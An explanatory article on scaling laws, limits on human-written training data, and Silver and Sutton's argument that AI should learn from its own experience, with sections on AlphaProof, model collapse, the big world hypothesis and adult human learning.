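# Learning from experience as a way past the limits of fixed training data

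## How a fixed dataset limits the useful size of a neural network

In artificial intelligence, learning from experience means learning from data that a system's own actions produce. The system acts, its environment responds, and the response changes how the system acts the next time. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, instead get most of their knowledge from a huge but finite collection of mostly human writing, and their developers then mostly leave them unchanged. In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton, two well-known researchers on learning by trial and error, argued that AI systems should learn mainly from experience. The idea is attractive partly because experience, unlike the world's stock of writing, does not run out, and the amount of data available strongly affects how large a network is worth building.

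People who discuss this idea often don't distinguish interactive learning from continual learning. In interactive learning, the learner's own actions produce the data, while continual learning goes on as new data arrive. A system can do either without the other. For example, a chess program can learn from millions of its own games and then stop learning, while a spam filter can learn every day from mail it didn't produce.

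### Parameters, tokens and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Its size is its number of parameters. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, a token averages about 0.8 words.

During pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its knowledge, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model predicts and about four more when the algorithm calculates the adjustment. Training therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is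 the number of training tokens.

As an example of current scale, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Only 49 billion of those parameters are used for a given token (a design called a mixture of experts), so pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek then applied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good examples from a field such as mathematics or coding, followed by reinforcement learning.

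Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) note in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that it is typically feasible to train a very large model only once, which makes it important to choose its size well beforehand. After training, the weights are fixed. The model can still adapt to the text in its current input, but the next conversation starts from the same weights.

### The loss formula

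In pretraining, the loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always split its probability evenly among six tokens, including the correct one, would have a loss of about 1.79.

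Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One formula described the final losses well:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, since writers often choose among several equally good words. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^b is the extra loss from having only D tokens to learn from, and so only a limited number of adjustments. A, B, a and b are positive constants estimated in the fit.

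If D cannot grow, E and B/D^b stay constant, and a larger network can only reduce A/N^a. Each tenfold increase in N divides that term by 10^a, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. The loss never falls below E + B/D^b, however large the network.

The constants have a slightly awkward history. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart, fitted the formula again and got noticeably different numbers. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. The refit is

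L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Epoch AI estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. With D set to that value, two tenfold increases in network size have the following effects.

| Parameters | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion | 0.0281 | 0.0106 | 1.856 | – | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
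| 15 trillion | 0.0126 | 0.0106 | 1.840 | 0.0155 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 150 trillion | 0.0057 | 0.0106 | 1.833 | 0.0069 | 2.7 × 10²⁹ |

Going from 15 to 150 trillion parameters lowers the loss by less than half as much as the previous tenfold increase and takes ten times as much compute, so the reduction per operation is about 22 times smaller. Growing the network beyond 150 trillion parameters, even without limit, could lower the loss by only another 0.0057. The original constants give nearly the same gains for the two tenfold increases, 0.0163 and 0.0075, so the pattern holds under either fit.

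The table's exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern they show, because the constants describe the networks, text and training methods of 2022, and the table applies them to networks up to about ten thousand times larger than any in the fit. On one full set of training runs, the newer formula in *Skaling* (2026) had about a third of the error of the Hoffmann form when extrapolating to larger networks, though the two did about equally well on the farthest extrapolations.

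### The compute-optimal size

Developers more often face a fixed budget of computation than a fixed dataset. Since the computation is about 6 × N × D, a larger network must then train on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained networks of many sizes within each of nine budgets and plotted the loss against size. The curve for each budget was U-shaped. The loss was higher at one end because the networks were too small to make good use of the text, and at the other because they were so large that the budget ran out after too few tokens. The size with the lowest loss is the compute-optimal size.

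As the computation available for training grows, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) should rise in about equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. This overturned the 2020 advice of Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended using ten times the computation to train a network 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Many large models of the time, including the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, were accordingly trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever their size. With the same amount of computation as Gopher, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a network a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%.

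By the refitted formula, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 0.026, yet Chinchilla, the smaller model, scored 7.6 points higher on the exam. The 0.0155 reduction in loss in the table above may well be worth having too, but nobody knows how much it would help at 15 trillion parameters, where the network has presumably already learned most of the easier things to learn from text.

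### How much text there is

The figure of 300 trillion tokens for the stock of public human text comes from *Will we run out of data?*, a 2024 forecast by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text on each and four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimated a total of around 510 trillion tokens. Much of this is junk, and they judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without hurting performance. They then multiplied the remainder by up to five, because a model can benefit from training on the same text several times. This gave 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

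The 300 trillion tokens already include repeated passes, so the number of distinct usable tokens is smaller, perhaps 50 to 200 trillion. Anyone who proposes to stretch the supply further by repeating data is partly counting the repetition twice.

Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training runs to use the whole stock of text at some point between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% range), with a median of 2028. They reasoned that training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, while the text on the indexed web grew by at most 10% a year.

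Epoch AI's forecast has changed little since then. Its September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, gives a stock of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens and dataset growth of 2.7-fold a year. It adds that human-written text might run out before 2030, but data in general should not, because models can also be trained on images, video and model-generated text. According to The Living Library, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still cites the forecast range of 2026 to 2032 and finds that synthetic data has not yet proved a full substitute for human data in pretraining. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens fit the forecast reasonably well, since a dataset of that size growing 2.7-fold a year would pass 300 trillion tokens in a little over two years, in the second half of 2028.

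### What 15 trillion parameters would mean

At 20 tokens per parameter, the optimal network for 300 trillion tokens has 15 trillion parameters. This is consistent with the projection by Hoffmann and colleagues that a network of 10 trillion parameters is best trained on 216 trillion tokens. The refitted constants would put the optimum nearer 22 trillion parameters, because in that fit the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute budgets grow. Uncertainty about the stock of data has a larger effect, since its range alone gives optimal sizes from 5 to 50 trillion parameters.

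The figure is for a network that uses all its parameters on every token and is trained on all the usable public text, with a fixed amount of training computation used as efficiently as possible. Such a run would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, some 54 times as many as the largest known training run, which was for Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ according to Epoch AI.

A developer with computation to spare can train a network of more than 15 trillion parameters on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. Using the Hoffmann formula, they calculate that undertraining on 300 trillion tokens can improve performance as much as a roughly hundredfold increase in computation would if the network and the text grew in the recommended ratio. Beyond that, the gains level off. Commercial developers have often done the opposite and overtrained, giving a smaller network far more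 text than the recommended ratio, because a smaller network costs less to run. Meta overtrained its Llama 3-70B model by a factor of ten. A company that overtrains will run out of text while its networks are still well below 15 trillion parameters.

The formula also overestimates how well large networks perform when text is scarce. It assumes that every training token is new, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. When text is scarce, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) recommends counting unique tokens separately from total training tokens, which equal the unique count times the number of passes. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier experiments, which found that up to about four passes worked almost as well as fresh text, that worthwhile gains continued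 to about 16 passes, and that gains ended at 40.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports experiments in which networks with 300 million parameters were trained on only 200 million tokens. After enough passes through the data, the loss began to rise because of overfitting, in which a network learns details peculiar to its training text at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text. Adding parameters eventually raised the loss too, whereas in the Hoffmann formula a larger N always lowers it at least a little.

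How soon this happens depends on the training method. Weight decay, which constantly pulls the parameters towards zero, makes it harder for a network to memorise its training data. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut their measure of overfitting by about 70%. They also found that, after a certain number of passes over the data, using extra computation to train a larger network helps more than using it for further passes. Better training methods can raise the useful network size for a given dataset, but they don't add information to the dataset.

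### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gets its data from an agent's actions and their effects. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a number called the reward, and the aim is a policy that obtains as much reward as possible.

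A program can learn noughts and crosses by playing against an opponent. Its policy assigns a probability to each legal move in every position, and at the start all legal moves are equally likely. An episode is one complete game. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After a win, the learning algorithm makes the program's moves in that game somewhat more probable, and after a loss, somewhat less. Good moves in lost games also become less probable, but these errors largely average out over thousands of games, and the program learns to play well without anyone showing it a correct move.

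For a language model, an episode might be one attempt at a mathematics problem, with a reward of 1 if the final answer is right. People no longer write the dataset beforehand. Each attempt adds to it, and a better policy produces attempts that a worse one would not have made. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and solutions, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of its own. The dataset size D can then grow with computation, but Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models trained on human text, and a model that generates its own data may follow a different scaling law.

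## The argument that AI should learn mainly from its own experience

Silver and Sutton set out their argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a chapter of the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*. Silver is best known for AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players, and Sutton for developing many of the basic methods of reinforcement learning. Crouse reported on their essay in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* in April 2025.

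### The premises

Silver and Sutton don't number their premises, but their argument needs six.

1. Useful human data are nearly used up. In mathematics, coding and science, models have already consumed most of the data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will. The forecasts in the previous section bear on this.
2. Imitating people is not enough to go far beyond them. Future theorems and technologies are missing from human data because nobody has come up with them yet. An important test is AlphaZero, which learned board games without human examples (see "Whether the best network size keeps rising when the learner makes its own data").
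3. A model soon outgrows any fixed method of making synthetic data. AlphaProof, described below, is a partial test, and the supply of new tasks is another (see "Where the experience and the rewards would come from").
4. Experience improves as the agent does. A stronger agent gets into situations that a weaker one would never reach, and can learn from them. How far this helps depends on whether larger networks can use the extra data, and on how much each attempt teaches (see "How much a learner can take from each interaction").
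5. The world can supply the rewards, so people don't have to judge every action (see "Where the experience and the rewards would come from").
6. Present methods are good enough to begin, given suitable algorithms. The difficulties of learning for a long time test this (see "Catastrophic forgetting", "Loss of the ability to learn" and "Where lessons are stored").

Silver and Sutton's first premise concerns only text that would still improve a strong model, which could run out sooner than the total stock of usable text that Epoch AI estimated. Silver and Sutton also write that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurements.

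They state the second premise in a weaker and a stronger form. Early in the essay, they write that imitation "likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence in many fields, and later that agents trained in human terms "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The weaker form is easier to defend, because a model that imitates millions of people can know more than any one of them, and some discoveries come from combining facts that specialists in different fields already know. Imitation helps much less when the missing fact is the result of an experiment nobody has run.

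A program that writes addition problems with numbers of up to three digits illustrates the third premise. It can produce problems forever, but more of them are useless once a model can reliably add such numbers. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls synthetic data "just a big mistake". His former student Khurram Javed explains that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good. For example, to make training data for a drone that navigates by echoes, somebody would first have to work out how such a drone should fly.

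The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that large teams of engineers have to build these simulators and correct them whenever they differ from real roads. He agreed that simulation is useful, but wants the agent to build its own simulator and correct it from experience. So he and the companies that use synthetic data disagree mostly about whether engineers or the agent should correct the source of the data.

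### What an experiential agent would be like

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to differ from earlier language models in four ways.

Each agent would have a stream of experience that could last for years. A chatbot usually has short conversations, and little carries over from one to the next. A health assistant with a long stream could follow a person's sleep and exercise for many months, learn which advice worked and adjust what it recommends. It could also recommend something unpleasant now for a benefit next year. Silver and Sutton take this idea from people and other animals, whose experience is continuous (see "What human learning in adulthood shows, and what it does not").

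The agents' actions and observations would be grounded, meaning that they would affect the world directly and observe the results, whereas a chatbot mostly exchanges text with a user. They could run code, operate a computer through its ordinary interface, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. But physical actions take time, and even a very capable agent couldn't finish a drug trial overnight. Silver and Sutton count this delay as a possible safety benefit because it may slow AI self-improvement, but it would also slow the supply of data.

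The agents' rewards would also be grounded in the consequences of their actions. An expert who marks a cake recipe after only reading it is giving a prior opinion, whereas someone who bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted is describing the recipe's consequences. Human feedback can therefore be part of experience, and Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience even though much of that experience involves people. They object to prior judgement because it stops an agent from discovering strategies that its judges underrate.

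No single measurement, such as profit or heart rate, would make a good goal for a general assistant. Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network that combines many measurements into one reward, depending on what the user wants. If the user asks to improve their fitness, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The agent learns to increase this reward, while the user's reported satisfaction slowly adjusts the network. A little human feedback could then guide a lot of independent learning, though critics doubt that such rewards would stay aligned with what people want.

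Lastly, the agents would not have to reason in human terms. Many language models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps in ordinary language, which they learned to do partly from human examples. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and they worry that imitation passes on human errors. A model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits and would have needed experiments to find out otherwise. They suggest giving the agent a world model, which predicts the consequences of the agent's actions, including the reward. The agent can then compare plans before acting and correct the model when a prediction fails. They accept that such agents may be harder to interpret.

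Of these four features, only streams require an agent to keep learning after deployment. A system that learns for a month and then stops could have the other three, and the essay's main example is largely such a system.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. In their essay, Silver and Sutton say that it started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker. They cite the July 2024 announcement by Google DeepMind (2024). Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) later published a full account, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

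An episode begins with a statement to prove or disprove. The agent sees what it has proved so far and what remains to be proved. Its actions are tactics, which are short commands that each carry out one step of a proof. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. The episode ends when Lean accepts a proof or the attempt reaches its compute limit.

AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network suggests promising tactics and estimates how many steps remain in a proof. A search procedure uses both to explore many possible lines of proof. When the search succeeds, the learning algorithm trains the network to predict the tactics in the successful proof. The network learns to immediately suggest tactics that previously took a search to find, so the next search starts from better suggestions and can solve harder problems. This is the improvement that the fourth premise describes.

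The system learned from the following data.

| Stage | Data from people | Data from AI | Computation (TPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, used about 50 times | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 300,000 examples of a tactic applied at some point in a proof | – | 10 |
| Translation into Lean | 1 million problems in ordinary language | 80 million formal problems | 100,000 |
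| Reinforcement learning | 10% of each training batch | 90% of each batch, from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs | 80,000 |

(A TPU-day is one day of work by one of Google's AI chips.)

The essay's figures are compatible with these. The 300,000 examples would come from 100,000 proofs if each proof contributed three steps on average. Hubert and colleagues count about 80 million formal problems rather than finished proofs, but 100 million proofs is plausible because the system attempted many problems several times.

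But the essay's comparison leaves out most of the human contribution. Before training on any formal proofs, AlphaProof had trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly human work, about 60,000 times as many as the 5 million tokens of tactics in the human proofs. People had also written the million original problems. A version of Google's language model Gemini translated them into Lean, usually in several ways. The translation took more computation than the reinforcement learning.

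Even so, experience clearly improved AlphaProof. It started reinforcement learning at the level it had reached with human data alone, then solved a growing share of problems it had never trained on. By the end, it could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry, with only 300 steps of search. Earlier versions didn't reach that level even with vastly more search.

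At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal, though the essay credits the medal to AlphaProof alone. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days to find each of its three solutions.

AlphaProof is awkward evidence for the third premise, because its 80 million formal problems were synthetic data. Gemini translated them from problems in natural language, and many of the translations were wrong. Its first attempt was correct 60% of the time on 50 representative IMO problems. But a wrong translation is still a mathematical statement that the agent can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the result either way. So an error-prone way of making problems can stay useful for a long time if the checker is reliable.

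The set of 80 million problems became less useful as AlphaProof improved, since only a fraction of them remained undecided by the end of training. For the hardest competition problems, the team had Gemini write hundreds of thousands of variants of each, and AlphaProof trained on those for days. After an average of 50 TPU-days of this training per problem, it solved 53.9% of the past IMO problems, compared with 43.7% after 12 TPU-hours of search alone.

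### Interactive and continual learning

At each step *t*, an agent receives an observation oₜ from its environment and uses its current weights to choose an action aₜ. The environment then returns a new observation oₜ₊₁ and sometimes a reward rₜ₊₁. Experience is the record of these observations, actions and rewards.

In interactive learning, a system trains on a record of its own choices and their results, so different choices would have led to different training data. In pretraining, the next page of text is the same whatever the model predicted for the last one.

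Sutton dislikes the term "continual learning". In the Sequoia Capital interview he calls all learning continual and adds, "It's just learning." But many AI systems do stop learning, including some that learn interactively.

| System | Do its own actions produce the data? | Does it keep learning in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Game program trained by self-play, then frozen | Yes | No |
| Language model retrained every month on the news | No | Yes, once a month |
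| Language model trained again and again on its own unchecked text | Yes, but no environment responds | Only if the retraining continues |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed list of maths problems | Yes | No |

The game program plays against a copy of itself, but its games are still real experience because the rules, which it can't change, determine who wins. Once its developers stop training it, an opponent who finds a weakness can exploit that weakness in game after game.

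The news model's training data stays current, but it doesn't show whether the model's advice was any good. If people publish what the model writes, the data may also come to include the model's own text. In the extreme case, a model trains only on its own unchecked text.

This can lead to model collapse, a gradual loss of quality and variety over generations of models trained on each other's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace it mainly to the limited size of each sample. Suppose a rare word makes up one token in a thousand. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that exactly matches a sample without the word will never produce it, and neither will any model trained on that model's output. Common words survive longer, but if each generation learns only from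 the one before, the text eventually loses all its variety. The networks' limited capacity and imperfect training add further errors.

To test this on a language model, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation on what it wrote. The first generation had a perplexity of 34, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens. Perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher in later generations. By the ninth, the model responded to a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The decline was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation.

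Collapse may also depend on the kind of network and data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which successive generations of networks can settle on stable, structured data, though these networks are much simpler than real language models.

AlphaProof also learns to predict its own output, yet it got better, probably because it learned from only some of what it wrote. Its search found proofs that the network alone would rarely have produced, and Lean rejected the wrong ones. Human data made up 10% of each batch, which may also have helped, since the same share prevented most of the decline in Shumailov's experiment.

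A model that trains on a fixed list of maths problems gains experience by attempting them, but it learns less from its attempts over time and can eventually run out of things to learn. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and provide no basis for favouring one method over another. AlphaProof's training system therefore prioritised new problems and those the agent solved only some of the time.

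AlphaProof's extra training on variants of a difficult problem is harder to classify. The system is still changing its weights while in use. But the training starts from the general network and produces a specialist for the problems at hand, so what the system learns doesn't build up over the years as it would in a stream of experience.

Language models that adapt within a conversation are another borderline case. The essay defines reinforcement learning to include both changing a network's weights and learning in context, from feedback in the current input. By that definition, a model with frozen weights that runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the mistake is learning from experience for as long as the conversation lasts. But when Huang mentioned the memories and in-context learning of current assistants in the interview, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change."

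### The big world hypothesis

According to the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton set out in a 2024 paper, no agent can learn everything it needs, because the world is always far more complex than the agent. In the interview, Sutton attributes this complexity to the many other agents in the world, each with its own mind. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations. The best approximation depends on where the agent is and what it is doing, so it has to learn again when its situation changes.

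*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) expresses the idea mathematically. An agent's capacity, c, is how much information about its past it can hold. Its error is how much worse it predicts, over an unlimited time, than a predictor that remembers everything. In a big world, the lowest possible error is proportional to 1/cᵏ, where k is a positive constant. If k is 1, an agent with ten times the capacity can reach a tenth of the error.

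Kumar and colleagues call this an absence of diminishing returns, but only the proportional gain stays the same. If the error starts at 1, two tenfold increases in capacity reduce it to 0.1 and then 0.01, so the second removes much less error than the first.

The size term in the previous section's loss formula, A/N^a, behaves the same way. Under the refitted constants, every tenfold increase in parameters divides it by about 2.2. An agent that collects useful data forever would have no fixed data term, so a larger network would always help.

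This argument assumes a world that follows the 1/cᵏ rule. Kumar and colleagues propose the rule as a requirement for good artificial test environments and didn't derive it from measurements of the real world. They also average the error over unlimited time, whereas a real agent has to learn from the experience it can collect in months or years.

The hypothesis also gives developers a reason to build smaller networks. A frozen network needs room for all the information it might ever need, while a delivery robot that keeps learning could store the details of one city and replace them when it moves to another. A smaller network also needs less computation for each update, so it can learn more often on the same hardware. According to a summary of a 2023 talk by Javed, published by the Canadian AI institute Amii, algorithms that learn continually and need little computation are preferable, and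 methods that work well for networks with spare parameters can fail in a big world.

In a big world, continual learning helps when recent experience is an especially good guide to what comes next. This is often true in ordinary life, since people tend to return to the same places, tasks and colleagues from one day to the next. But it is not always true. Suppose an agent has to answer questions from a huge encyclopaedia, has room to remember only a thousandth of the pages, and is equally likely to be asked about any page at any time. Replacing one remembered page with another would not improve its performance. Kumar and colleagues recognise this exception.

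Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, model the agent as a program running inside a larger computation, which is its environment. The agent is therefore smaller than its world, however large it grows. They define a goal called interactivity, which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. They prove that an agent pursuing this goal is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. The second result depends heavily on the goal, because their practical measure of interactivity counts how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors. If the part that makes predictions stops learning, the agent scores zero by definition. The theorem doesn't show that a chess program, for example, has to keep learning to play well.

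Their experiments are more informative about network size. Each agent observed only its own actions and had to keep producing new behaviour that it could learn to predict. Agents with linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, continued to do this, and deeper or wider networks did better. Agents with nonlinear networks, which nearly all modern AI uses, soon failed. Extra capacity may therefore help little in a big world unless the network can also keep learning.

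Researchers are now working on test problems and methods for these conditions. Levandowski, D'Eramo and colleagues, including Javed and Sutton, organised *RL in Big Worlds*, an August 2026 workshop in Montreal on agents that can observe only a small part of the world at a time.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. By September, six more people had joined as cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that could beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II. The company needs a lot of hardware,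 and Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that it will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google's cloud service. It will use them to build what Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls reinforcement learning "superlearners".

Sutton's own company, Oak Lab, focuses on continual learning. He left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to start it with Javed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. They want to build an agent that learns in real time and, according to Nichols (2026) in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, hope it will one day run on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Their target is a trillion parameters, so they don't intend to save power by making the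 network small.

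## What human learning in adulthood shows, and what it does not

An adult who takes up a new trade at 50 learns interactively and continually, with a brain that stopped growing decades earlier. People are therefore the natural precedent for the long streams of experience that Silver and Sutton want to give AI agents, though they are a weaker precedent for large networks.

### What adults go on learning

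Vocabulary grows for most of life. *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of an online test taken by 221,268 people. Each test mixed 67 real words, drawn from a list of 61,800, with 33 invented ones, and participants marked the words they knew. To correct for guessing, the researchers subtracted the percentage of invented words marked from the percentage of real words marked. Someone who marked 50 real words and one invented word would score about 72%.

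The median 20-year-old native speaker of American English knew 42,000 words, not counting names or inflected forms such as plurals, and the median 60-year-old knew 48,200. The difference amounts to about one new word every two days over those 40 years. A child who starts at age two has to learn more than six a day to know 42,000 by age 20.

Vocabulary growth may slow in adulthood because adults meet fewer new words, not because they are worse at learning them. Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that someone who gets all their language from conversation has met about 234 million words by the age of 20 and 700 million by 60. Most are repeats, so the number of different word forms they have met rises only from 84,000 to 157,000. *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words* describes a similar slowdown. Scores on a Catalan test rose by 3.8 percentage points between the ages of 20 and 30, but by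 only 0.6 points between 60 and 70.

Both studies compared different people at different ages, and 60-year-olds who take vocabulary tests online may be unusually interested in words. The English test measured only recognition, and people can actively use fewer than half the words they recognise. People learn most words from what others say and write, so vocabulary is better evidence for continual learning than for learning from one's own actions.

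London taxi drivers are better evidence on both points. To get a licence, a trainee has to learn the layout of about 25,000 streets and pass a series of exams, which usually takes three to four years. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned the brains of 79 male trainees at the start of training and invited them back three to four years later. Of those who returned, 39 had qualified and 20 had not. Another 31 men who weren't training also had two scans.

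At the start, the three groups had similar memory, intelligence and brain scans. By the end, every qualified trainee had more grey matter than before in the back of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. Woollett and Maguire found no significant change elsewhere in these trainees' brains, and none in the other two groups.

Learning the streets probably caused the increase, but the half of the trainees who qualified were not selected at random. They had studied for 35 hours a week, compared with 17 for those who failed, and they may have been genetically predisposed to this kind of change. The group that failed was also small, so a slight increase in it would have been hard to detect.

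The learning also had a drawback. The newly qualified drivers were worse than the men who hadn't trained at recalling a complicated figure after 30 minutes. *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, a 2009 study by the same researchers, had found that working taxi drivers remembered fewer new word pairs than other people. The front of the hippocampus was smaller in working drivers, and smallest in those who had driven for longest. It did not shrink measurably in the trainees, though it might do so later. In experienced drivers, the hippocampus may therefore have redistributed its tissue more than it grew.

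### What becomes harder

Many mental abilities peak early, but at different ages. *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, an analysis of scores on a standard adult intelligence test, found that verbal comprehension peaked between 45 and 54 and stayed fairly stable into the early seventies, while processing speed fell steadily from the early twenties. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* puts the peak at age 22 for executive function, which includes planning and self-control, at 28 for memory of events, and at 34 for working memory, which holds information for immediate use.

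The age at which memory starts to decline is less certain than these figures suggest. In *Cognitive performance from childhood to old age and intergenerational correlations*, a Finnish study of people aged 7 to 92, learning and memory peaked before 20. But *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories*, which pooled repeated tests of 14,389 adults, found no clear decline in memory until after 50. These findings could both be right if memory declines very slowly at first, but the studies also used different tests. Either way, people keep gaining knowledge for decades after some of the abilities that help them learn have begun to weaken.

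Second-language grammar is a well-known example of something adults find difficult to learn. Among people who live surrounded by the new language, those who started young usually end up knowing it better, even after decades of practice. *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* accepts this but criticises the statistics behind the stronger claim that people learn languages well only during a limited period early in life. According to *Beyond age*, the prevalent view is still that late starters typically don't reach a native level.

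How many late learners reach the native range depends on which native speakers they are compared with. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* reports the scores of two groups of native speakers on the same grammar test. The normal range was 83 to 100 in a group that roughly matched the British population, and 89 to 100 in a group with about two more years of education. A late learner who scored 85 would be within the first range but below the second.

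### Synapses and seconds

In AIhub's 2022 interview *What is AI?*, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said the brain has about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses, the connections between nerve cells. He estimated that a person's eyes come to rest on something 5 to 10 billion times in a life. If each of these fixations is a training example, the brain has at least 10,000 synapses per example. DeepSeek-V4 has the opposite balance, with about 20 training tokens for each parameter.

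Statisticians traditionally expected a model with far more parameters than data to memorise its examples and learn nothing general. Hinton tried the brain's ratio of parameters to data on a network that recognises handwritten digits. With 60,000 training images, the network needed roughly half a billion parameters to match that ratio, and it worked. He explained that such a network very quickly stops making errors on the training images, then stops learning before it can overfit. In O'Reilly's *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, he also mentioned a theory that nerve cells fire noisily because noise prevents overfitting, but added that nobody knows whether this is the reason.

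A very large brain could make sense if synapses take few resources and experience is scarce. A developer can use a smaller model and train it on more data, but an animal can't get more experience by having fewer synapses. It may therefore do best with many more synapses than the ratio of parameters to training data in language models would suggest. This comparison is loose, because synapses don't correspond exactly to parameters and a glance around a room is certainly not equivalent to a token.

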